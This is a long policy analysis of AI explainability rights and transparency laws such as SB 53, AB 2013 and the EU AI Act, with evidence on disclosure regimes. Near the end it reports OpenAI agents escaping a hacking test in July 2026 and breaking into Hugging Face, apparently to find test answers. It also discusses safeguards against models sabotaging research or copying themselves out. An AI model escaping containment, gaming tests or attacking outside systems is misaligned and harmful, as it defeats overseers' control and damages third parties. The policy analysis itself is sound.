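Pamuk proposes instead what she calls a system-level justification. The officials who run a system would have to defend it in public, in ordinary language. They would explain what it is for, what they set it to optimize, which mistakes they were prepared to accept, and who gains and loses from it. Citizens would then judge these answers by political standards they debate among themselves, as they would judge a new budget.

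The US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy, announced in March 2025, used AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups. The government reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first six weeks. A counterfactual explanation would tell a student which phrases to avoid. A list of the phrases that weighed most heavily would raise suspicions that only experts could pursue. Under Pamuk's proposal, the government would have to explain how it defined support for terrorism, whether the tool affected some nationalities more than others, and how many innocent students it would accept losing their visas for each real sympathiser it caught. People could form opinions about these choices without knowing how a neural network works.

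Pamuk's best evidence comes from Britain. In 2020 the government cancelled A-level exams, which decide university places, because of the pandemic. An algorithm assigned grades instead, using each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. Nearly 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years, which let people trace the unfairness to a choice someone had made. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department left their posts. In Pamuk's view, the algorithm had broken no law, so it would have passed a check on legal compliance.

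The students had unusual advantages, though. They got their results at the same time, knew what grades they had expected, and could compare results with classmates. Bank customers usually get their refusals one at a time and in private. Officials also write their own justifications, so Busuioc and colleagues' worry about explanations replacing documents applies here too, and is a good reason to demand both explanations and documents. Pamuk herself treats disclosure as necessary but insufficient.

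Her proposal also depends on people who are willing to argue back. Kemper and Kolkman call such people a critical audience and describe how openness can discourage them. The British government released the 2050 Calculator, a model of energy use and emissions, as open-source software so that anyone could examine it. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people had become less inclined to dispute the results, apparently because an open model seemed trustworthy. This is only their impression, but it resembles what happened when people saw the formula for apartment prices.

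Expert audiences can be uncritical too. The US Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed the British pensions model Pensim2, used the same type of model. This made it well qualified to review Pensim2 but unlikely to question whether that type of model was a good idea. One of Pensim2's developers admitted to having no idea how colleagues had arrived at some of its numbers.

Idaho requires all documents, data and records about certain criminal justice algorithms to be open for anyone to inspect, audit and test. But O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Challenges of Implementing AI With "Democratic Values"*, found few signs that civil society groups in the state had the resources to use this access.

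### What European law requires

The European Union gives individuals the clearest legal claim to an explanation. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company or public body makes an important, purely automated decision about them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to explanation.

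The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer as a poor risk. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that rating.

The Court ruled that people are entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual, so Pamuk's criticism applies to it. A company could comply by explaining that a different postcode would have raised a customer's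 score, and the ruling does not oblige it to defend using postcodes.

A company cannot refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. If it thinks an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access when that would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow this blanket rule. The customer may still get only part of the information, and must then rely on an official who has seen the rest.

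Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. It covers decisions based on the output of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in lending, hiring, education and welfare. People can invoke it if a decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system, such as a bank, must then explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one does not require the decision to be purely automated, so a bank cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. It does not apply where EU law already provides such a right.

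Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 an amendment postponed the rules for the high-risk systems that the article covers to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so a lawyer might argue that it already applies. But the postponed rules also determine which systems count as high-risk, so people probably cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

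### What one explanation can do

An individual can use a single explanation to correct a wrong address or a debt that belongs to someone else, send in a missing document, apply to another lender, or decide that an appeal is worthwhile. All of these uses depend on the explanation being specific and on someone being obliged to reconsider. Vredenburgh accepts that an explanation of why the state refused a benefit cannot help overturn the refusal if there is no way to appeal.

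Like the families in the Dutch benefits scandal, though, she usually cannot tell from her own case whether the rule is bad. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a company's hiring test, and the company hires 60 of the men and 40 of the women. American regulators use a rule of thumb that a hiring procedure looks discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's. Here the women's rate is 67 per cent of the men's. The company could send each of the 60 rejected women a truthful letter saying that her score was too low, and none of the letters would include either group's success rate. A regulator could demand the figures from the company, and a journalist or a union could estimate them by asking enough applicants.

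Sometimes outsiders find a fault in the rule that individuals can then use. The Australian government's automated system, Robodebt, sent people notices to repay welfare benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly across every fortnight. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of seasonal work and nothing for the rest of the year would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had rightly claimed benefits. The amount on a debt notice would not have revealed this. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people with irregular work could recognise the mistake and dispute their debts without a detailed explanation of their own case. However, Robodebt used a one-line rule that anybody could follow, and a campaign would find it much harder to summarise a neural network.

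This is why Vredenburgh wants her free experts to collect cases as well as explain them. An adviser who has seen several hundred refusals from the same bank can notice a pattern that no single customer could. She also learns which appeals succeed, which gives her some of the feedback that most participants in the experiments lacked. In the EU, people can already ask a suitable non-profit organisation to bring a data protection complaint on their behalf. But somebody has to pay the advisers, and Idaho's experience suggests that a right to inspect does not produce them. Even well-informed citizens may not act, and trials that gave voters information about their politicians have often found little effect on voting.

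The two European rights also do not cover the decisions that give frontier developers most of their power. If a bank turns someone down, she can ask for an explanation because the decision was about her. A developer's decision to train a larger model, or to release one despite a warning, is not about anyone in particular, so no individual can use either right to demand the reasons for it. On Lazar's argument, the public may still be owed an explanation, but it would have to get one through laws that make companies publicly disclose what they are doing.

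## What must AI companies disclose, and do they comply?

The European Union has legally required companies that build general-purpose AI to disclose information since August 2025, and California has done so since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois enacted a similar one in mid-2026. Most of the largest developers have published something in response, but much of it is too general to be useful, and outsiders can seldom check it.

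### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has become the model for other states. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader safety bill, SB 1047, and commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) that he was adding the report's proposals to SB 53. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it before he signed.

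The main duties fall on large frontier developers, which McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of how it assessed catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

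Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent threat, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The public does not see these reports. From 2027, the office will publish only anonymized, combined information about them. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they explain why.

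A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data and applies to almost any developer, large or small, that offers generative AI to Californians. New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. KPMG (2026) describes the Illinois law as building on California's and New York's.

The EU's AI Act requires model makers to publish a summary of their training data. They must also give technical documentation to companies that build on their models and, on request, to the European Commission's AI Office. Makers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office.

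| Law | What companies must disclose | Who receives it | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework, a report with each release, incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| AB 2013 (California) | A high-level summary of training data | The public | No designated agency | $2,500 per violation, under a general law on unfair competition |
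| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety framework, incidents | The public; a state office for incidents | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| AI Act (EU), general-purpose models | Training-data summary, technical documentation, incidents for the most capable models | The public for the summary; the AI Office and business customers for the rest | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

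Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* also gives the maximum penalty under SB 53 as $1 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005 per cent of a year's sales, while the European maximum would be equivalent to $600 million. The Californian total could be higher if the company committed several violations. But in the earlier deterrence example, a $1 million penalty did not stop a company that stood to gain $100,000, and releasing a popular model a week early could be worth far more than that.

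The European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use this power.

### Free speech, trade secrets and Washington

Some companies have gone to court instead of complying. A California law required large social media companies to tell the state how they defined hate speech, extremism and misinformation. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the right to free speech because it made companies take a position on controversial questions rather than state plain facts about a product. California settled the case in 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirement.

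xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued over AB 2013 in December 2025. Its complaint calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argues that data sets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI also objects that the law forces it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown that it would have to reveal a trade secret. OpenAI had by then complied with a few general paragraphs that could hardly have helped a competitor.

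The two objections push legislators in opposite directions. After X Corp. v. Bonta, a law is safer if it demands facts, such as test results, rather than a company's opinion about what counts as an acceptable risk. But companies are most likely to defend precise facts as trade secrets. A legislator who wanted to avoid both kinds of lawsuit would ask for general facts, roughly as AB 2013 does.

The federal government might also override the states. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House has since proposed a national framework under which federal law would override many of them. The president cannot repeal a state law by order, so overriding one would take a court ruling or an Act of Congress. In August 2026 KPMG still called the state laws' future unclear.

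More states are considering similar bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus that developers should be required to publish safety frameworks. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, in which case California, New York and Illinois could set the rules for the whole country.

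### The specification gap

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), Shen, Liu and colleagues identify three gaps in transparency laws on training data. A law has a specification gap if the information it requires cannot serve the law's purpose. It has an enforcement gap if nobody makes companies disclose the information or checks that it is true. It has an outcome gap if accurate disclosures change neither what companies do nor what the public understands.

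Supporters of AB 2013 wanted Californians to know enough about training data to choose between AI products. Trade unions hoped workers would learn what data was used to train the systems that evaluate them. Opponents objected that the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets. Legislators responded by replacing "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and letting companies give the amount of data as a general range.

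A company must therefore disclose whether its training data include copyrighted work, but a novelist already assumes they do and wants to know whether they include her novel. To find out, she would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, the ability to submit a document and learn whether the training data contain it. Someone worried about their personal information would need the same access, but no law that Shen and colleagues examined requires companies to provide it.

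Membership access would be expensive and might reveal how a company prepares its data. A search for exact wording could also miss paraphrases and translations. Even if a model repeats a passage word for word, the passage may not have been in its training data, because models can piece text together from other material.

Training data are the wrong thing to disclose for some purposes. To prevent discrimination, for example, it is more direct to test the finished model. An auditor would need a large random sample of the data to find out whether they represent the population, and the answer would not establish whether the model is fair. A developer can train a fair model on unrepresentative data by giving some examples more weight, and a model can be biased even if its training data are representative.

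OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted documents under AB 2013. OpenAI's is short and lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, categories that together cover nearly every possible source. Google's is also short and applies to all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic's is the most detailed, and the company tries to address every item in the law. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

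### The enforcement gap

Advocates of AI transparency often compare it to nutrition labels on food, a comparison that Shen and colleagues think should worry them. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food in 1994, it found that 48 per cent had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency and its counterpart at the Department of Agriculture later stopped using random samples to verify labels. Between 1998 and 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

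Private lawsuits have not filled the gap either. Under federal law, American consumers cannot sue over food labels, though competitors can. The juice company POM Wonderful won the right to sue Coca-Cola over a drink that contained very little pomegranate, but a jury later sided with Coca-Cola.

Nobody can work out from a finished model how many documents it was trained on, whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the company paid the workers who labelled that data. To check a company's disclosures on these points, regulators would need access to its records or a complaint from someone who knew the truth.

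AB 2013 has no dedicated enforcer. California's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's general unfair competition law. Private parties can sue under the same law, but only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they cannot collect the civil penalty. A novelist, for example, would have to show that she lost money because the company failed to disclose its use of her book, rather than because of the use itself.

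A company may also have good reason to break AB 2013, since full disclosure could help copyright owners sue. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. At $2,500 per violation, a company would have to break AB 2013 600,000 times to owe that much in penalties. A company that withheld the information could still be sued, but the law gives it little reason to disclose evidence against itself.

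New York City's Local Law 144 has a different weakness, because it lets companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose between candidates have had to commission a yearly bias audit and post a summary of the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for these audits at 391 employers. They found audits for 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and found the notices that the law also requires for 13.

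The other 373 employers may not have been breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer decides whether it does. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that uses no such tool from one that has decided its tool isn't covered, or one that ignores the law. A better rule would make every large employer post either an audit or a signed statement that it does not need one. A false statement would then be a clear violation.

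The city did little to find out which employers were complying. Its consumer protection agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In 2025, auditors from the state comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### The outcome gap

Even an accurate label can have odd effects. After the United States required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies are less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. In its AB 2013 document, Google similarly states that its data sets "may include" copyrighted material and personal information. That protects Google from the charge of hiding anything, but it gives nobody a reason to choose one Google product over another.

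Consumers also need alternatives. Most developers train their models on as much of the internet as they can, so someone who objects to the use of copyrighted work may find no good model trained without it. Like Busuioc and colleagues, Shen and colleagues would rather rely on journalists, academics and campaign groups to interpret disclosures for the public. But these groups can only do so if companies disclose something more specific than "publicly available data".

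### Are companies becoming more secretive?

The most systematic evidence about AI companies' openness comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a voluntary exercise that scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing it used to train its main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025.

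However, the three editions did not measure the same thing. In 2023 the researchers scored ten companies on information that was already public. In 2024 they kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. These companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, so the request for reports probably caused much of the 21-point rise. The rise was still a real gain in transparency, because the answers became public.

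In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added questions about how companies acquire data, monitor their models and track their use. They also changed which companies they scored. The 13 companies included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of them.

New companies explain part of the fall, since xAI scored only 14. But scores also fell at six companies that had taken part before:

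| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Harder questions could easily account for the first three. Mistral was one of the six companies whose information the researchers had to find themselves, so its score may partly reflect a refusal to fill in the form. Meta's and OpenAI's losses are harder to explain. Some companies also stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

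The Index is therefore good evidence that most of these companies disclose little and that some disclose less than before, but it is not good evidence that transparency fell by 17 points. It also measures only whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true or useful.

IBM scored 95 in 2025, so a high score is possible. IBM and the two runners-up, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may be able to insist on answers before signing a contract. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five scored members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one. If so, publicity alone will not get them to disclose much more.

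### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires companies both to publish a safety framework and to follow it. The first prominent accusation that a company had broken its framework came within six weeks.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), treats it as the company's first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity, a level at which OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that these included protection against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without the required safeguards.

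OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). In the system card, OpenAI calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and concedes that it could suggest that High cyber capability alone requires the safeguards for internal use. OpenAI had intended to require them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Its indirect tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

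OpenAI's intended rule is reasonable, because a model that can hack but can't work for long without human help is less likely to carry out a long campaign of sabotage. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. It also said OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

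The system card also weakens OpenAI's case on autonomy, because in it OpenAI admits that it had no robust way to test for autonomy. The company rated the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution because it could not rule that capability out, but for autonomy it relied on having no evidence that the capability was there. It was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not have been adequate as a formal safeguard against the risks of internal use.

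The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The state appears to have taken no public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex by early December 2026. California sued OpenAI in November, but over later incidents in which the company's AI agents attacked outside computer systems. The opening of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

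Disclosure itself worked fairly well here. A small group of outsiders compared two public documents and made a precise accusation within days. In the deterrence condition, q and c were both high, but s, the chance that a forum would act, was uncertain.

The case also shows a problem with enforcing promises that companies write for themselves, since OpenAI both wrote the rule and later explained what it had meant. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires companies to do little more than adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about following it. A company that is nearly found in breach of a strict promise may write a looser one next time. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. If they read safety frameworks the same way, vague wording would put the company at risk instead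 of protecting it.

### Models that stay inside the company

The safeguards in that dispute concerned OpenAI's own use of its model, which most disclosure rules barely cover. AB 2013 applies when a developer makes a system available to Californians, and the EU's rules apply when a company puts a model on the market. SB 53 requires a public report on a model only when the developer releases it. A company can therefore train a powerful model and use it for months to write code or do research before having to report on it publicly.

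The models a company uses internally can be more dangerous than the ones it sells. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards from models while it experiments with them, and that the models it is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. In its system card, OpenAI accepts the more limited point that strong hacking ability makes internal use riskier, because it would help a model that tried to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company.

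The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. But the public doesn't receive the summary, and the office sees only what the company has chosen to assess and include.

SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but a loss of control over a model generally counts as one only if someone dies or is injured. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test in July 2026 and hacked another company, the state found that the incident did not meet this threshold. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered it.

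Legislators could instead require a report when a company starts using a model internally, or when a training run passes a certain size. Companies would object that they would have to describe unfinished models that change every week, and that the details could help competitors or hackers. Sending the reports confidentially to a regulator would address most of the concern about competitors and hackers, but companies would still have to describe unfinished models. The public would also have to rely on the regulator, so someone would need to check that it read the reports.

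### Evidence for better rules

The best defence of these laws is the evidence they are supposed to produce, whether or not they prevent harm now. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes a dilemma for policymakers. AI changes so fast that writing detailed rules early may lock in bad ones, but waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks. Evidence from SB 53 is supposed to make this dilemma easier. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, while public bodies verify their claims.

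People with quite different views of regulation accept this argument. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the usually pro-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes disclosure as the "information infrastructure" for later policy.

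The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives this defence some support. Because OpenAI had to publish its framework and a report on the model, legislators could learn that a leading developer had no reliable test for long-range autonomy, and that a future law should probably define the term. But OpenAI had published such documents before SB 53 existed, so it might well have published these anyway.

The July incident supports the defence less, because the evidence came from an attack that the law had not required OpenAI to report. The incident did lead to calls for stricter rules, including one from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In December the Attorney General and a state senator announced a bill that would impose "speed limits" on AI development, CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports.

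Verification is less developed than disclosure. State lawmakers have called it "unclear" whether AI companies are following state law, Mission Local reports. Shen and colleagues found little AI expertise within California's government. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February 2026 that he was building an AI accountability programme, which may help (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Since working on their report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

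If disclosure is meant to produce evidence, companies should at least have to answer the same questions in the same format. The EU already gives them a template for summarising training data. SB 53 lets each company organise its framework as it likes, and AB 2013 does not prescribe a format either, so a researcher comparing two developers must first work out whether they are describing the same thing.

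## When has disclosure changed what organisations do?

AI disclosure laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on companies. But governments have required banks, hospitals, restaurants and politicians to disclose information for decades, and researchers have had time to study the effects. The results vary widely, and the most important finding from one famous success has since failed to hold up.

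### Information people can act on

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines eighteen policies that require organisations to publish specific facts in the hope of changing their behaviour. It describes the intended process as a cycle. People must notice the information and act on it, for example by eating somewhere else. The organisation must then notice their response and decide to improve rather than lose them.

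Many of the eighteen disclosure policies were ineffective, and some were counterproductive. The better ones gave people information when they were making a decision. For example, diners see a hygiene grade in a restaurant window as they decide whether to eat there. People who saw the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the United States introduced in 2002 learned that the danger had risen, but not what to do about it.

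Mortgage lending is a closer precedent for AI, because hardly any borrowers read the data. American banks have had to report where they lend since 1975, and Congress later added the race of applicants. Community groups and journalists analysed the figures. They could also take them to regulators, because a 1977 law tells regulators to consider how well a bank serves poorer neighbourhoods when deciding whether to let it merge. A bank that wanted to merge therefore had good reason to negotiate with a group that might object. Frontier developers don't need anyone's permission to train a model, so a critic with equally good figures has less bargaining power.

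### Did restaurant grades prevent food poisoning?

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing restaurants with A, B or C cards based on their hygiene inspections. Some cities in the county made owners display the card, while others left it up to them. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) compared restaurants before and after the change. Inspection scores rose by roughly 5 per cent. Customers also seemed to care, since revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. Jin and Leslie then compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and concluded that the cards had reduced admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent.

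That last figure, which made the study famous, was probably wrong. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the question with better data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its cards, so admissions there were going to fall anyway. When Ho and colleagues ran the same analysis on other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

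The higher scores and the shift in revenue may still be real, but the scores come from inspectors, who know what an owner stands to lose. An A required 90 points, and after the cards arrived a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90 or just above. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A. AI companies often run their own safety tests, so they are presumably more tempted than the inspectors were to inflate a borderline score.

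Disclosure can also make conduct substantially worse. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery by hospital and surgeon. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues compared Medicare patients there with those in other states in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They found that surgeons started operating on healthier people and that sicker patients did worse. The states had adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see things about a patient that the adjustment misses.

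### One press release or 210 inspections

The best evidence that publicity works comes from American workplaces. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety rules, began to issue a press release whenever it fined an employer above a cutoff of about $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares what happened around employers fined just above and just below the cutoff. These employers had usually done much the same thing, so the comparison isolates the effect of the press release. After a press release, other workplaces nearby broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect as one press release.

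This effect is much larger than a sceptic about transparency would expect, but the press release named a particular employer, described a violation that government inspectors had already verified, and announced a fine. Anyone running a similar workplace could see that the same inspectors might come to them next. In the deterrence condition, the publicity would have raised both the penalty F and employers' estimate of s, the chance that a forum acts, whereas a safety report that an AI company writes about itself raises neither.

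### Corruption and voters

Lindstedt and Naurin (2010), in *Transparency Is Not Enough*, compared countries to find out when openness goes with less corruption. They distinguish transparency from publicity, which requires that the information reach people. Openness helped mainly in countries where people were educated, the media reached them and elections were free and fair. Information that governments released about themselves helped less than information controlled by others, above all a free press.

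Comparisons between countries are weak evidence of causation, because countries with a free press also differ from others in many other ways, and most corruption figures measure perceived corruption. Still, the second finding is a concern for AI policy, because safety frameworks and system cards consist almost entirely of information that companies release about themselves.

A case from Uganda is more encouraging. In 1995 schools there received only about a fifth of the grants that the central government sent them, and local officials kept most of the rest. The government began publishing the transfers in newspapers, so that head teachers and parents would know what their schools were owed. By 2001 schools were getting more than 80 per cent. *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2005) found that the share rose more in schools close to a newspaper outlet. *Putting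 the Power of Transparency in Context* (Hubbard, 2007) argues that the government also reformed school funding in several other ways over the same years, so publishing the transfers may have had less effect than it is credited with.

Disclosure has had less effect on how people vote. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on Metaketa, a project that coordinated seven randomised trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, India, Mexico and Uganda. Before an election, each team gave some voters information about how their politicians had performed, then compared their votes with other people's. The teams agreed in advance how to pool their results, so that nobody could leave out a trial that found no effect. The Indian team could not complete its trial, but the pooled results from the others showed no overall effect on how people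 voted, whether the news was better or worse than they had expected. In Mexico, leaflets about misspent money helped the parties in office on average, apparently because voters had assumed something worse.

Publishing audits affected elections in Brazil. From 2003 the federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared municipalities whose audits were published before the 2004 election with those whose audits were published afterwards. If auditors had found two violations, publication before the vote reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, and by more in places with a local radio station. Unlike a leaflet, a radio report reaches listeners across town on the same day, and they know that their neighbours have heard it too.

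Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and raised the chance of legal action by 20 per cent. According to their model, most of the reduction came from fear of penalties other than losing votes, such as prosecution. So the courts probably did more than voters to prevent corruption, even where voters did punish it.

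### Naming companies in an AI audit

Disclosure has had a well-known success in AI, though not a recent one. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing whether a photograph shows a man or a woman, and they named the companies. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. All three products did far worse on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin.

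Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the percentage of darker-skinned women whom each product misclassified.

| Company or product | Named in the first audit? | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
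| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

Within seven months of the study, all three companies it named had released new versions, and the error rates had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named, could have read the study and checked their own products, but they still did badly. This suggests that being named mattered more than knowing about the problem.

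This evidence is only suggestive, though. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they might have improved just as much from a worse starting point, and two companies are a small comparison group. Raji and Buolamwini also reused the original photographs, so a company could have improved its software on that kind of picture without improving it on others.

Amazon disputed the results and went on selling facial recognition to the police. The bigger changes came in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Within a few days, IBM left the general facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, at least temporarily. Police forces could still buy it from other firms, such as Clearview AI. The audit had led companies to reduce embarrassing error rates, which probably won them customers, but it took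 mass protests to make them give up any customers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how good its AI agents were at hacking. Hundreds of them got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data sets, apparently to find the answers to the test. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including one more capable than any it had released.

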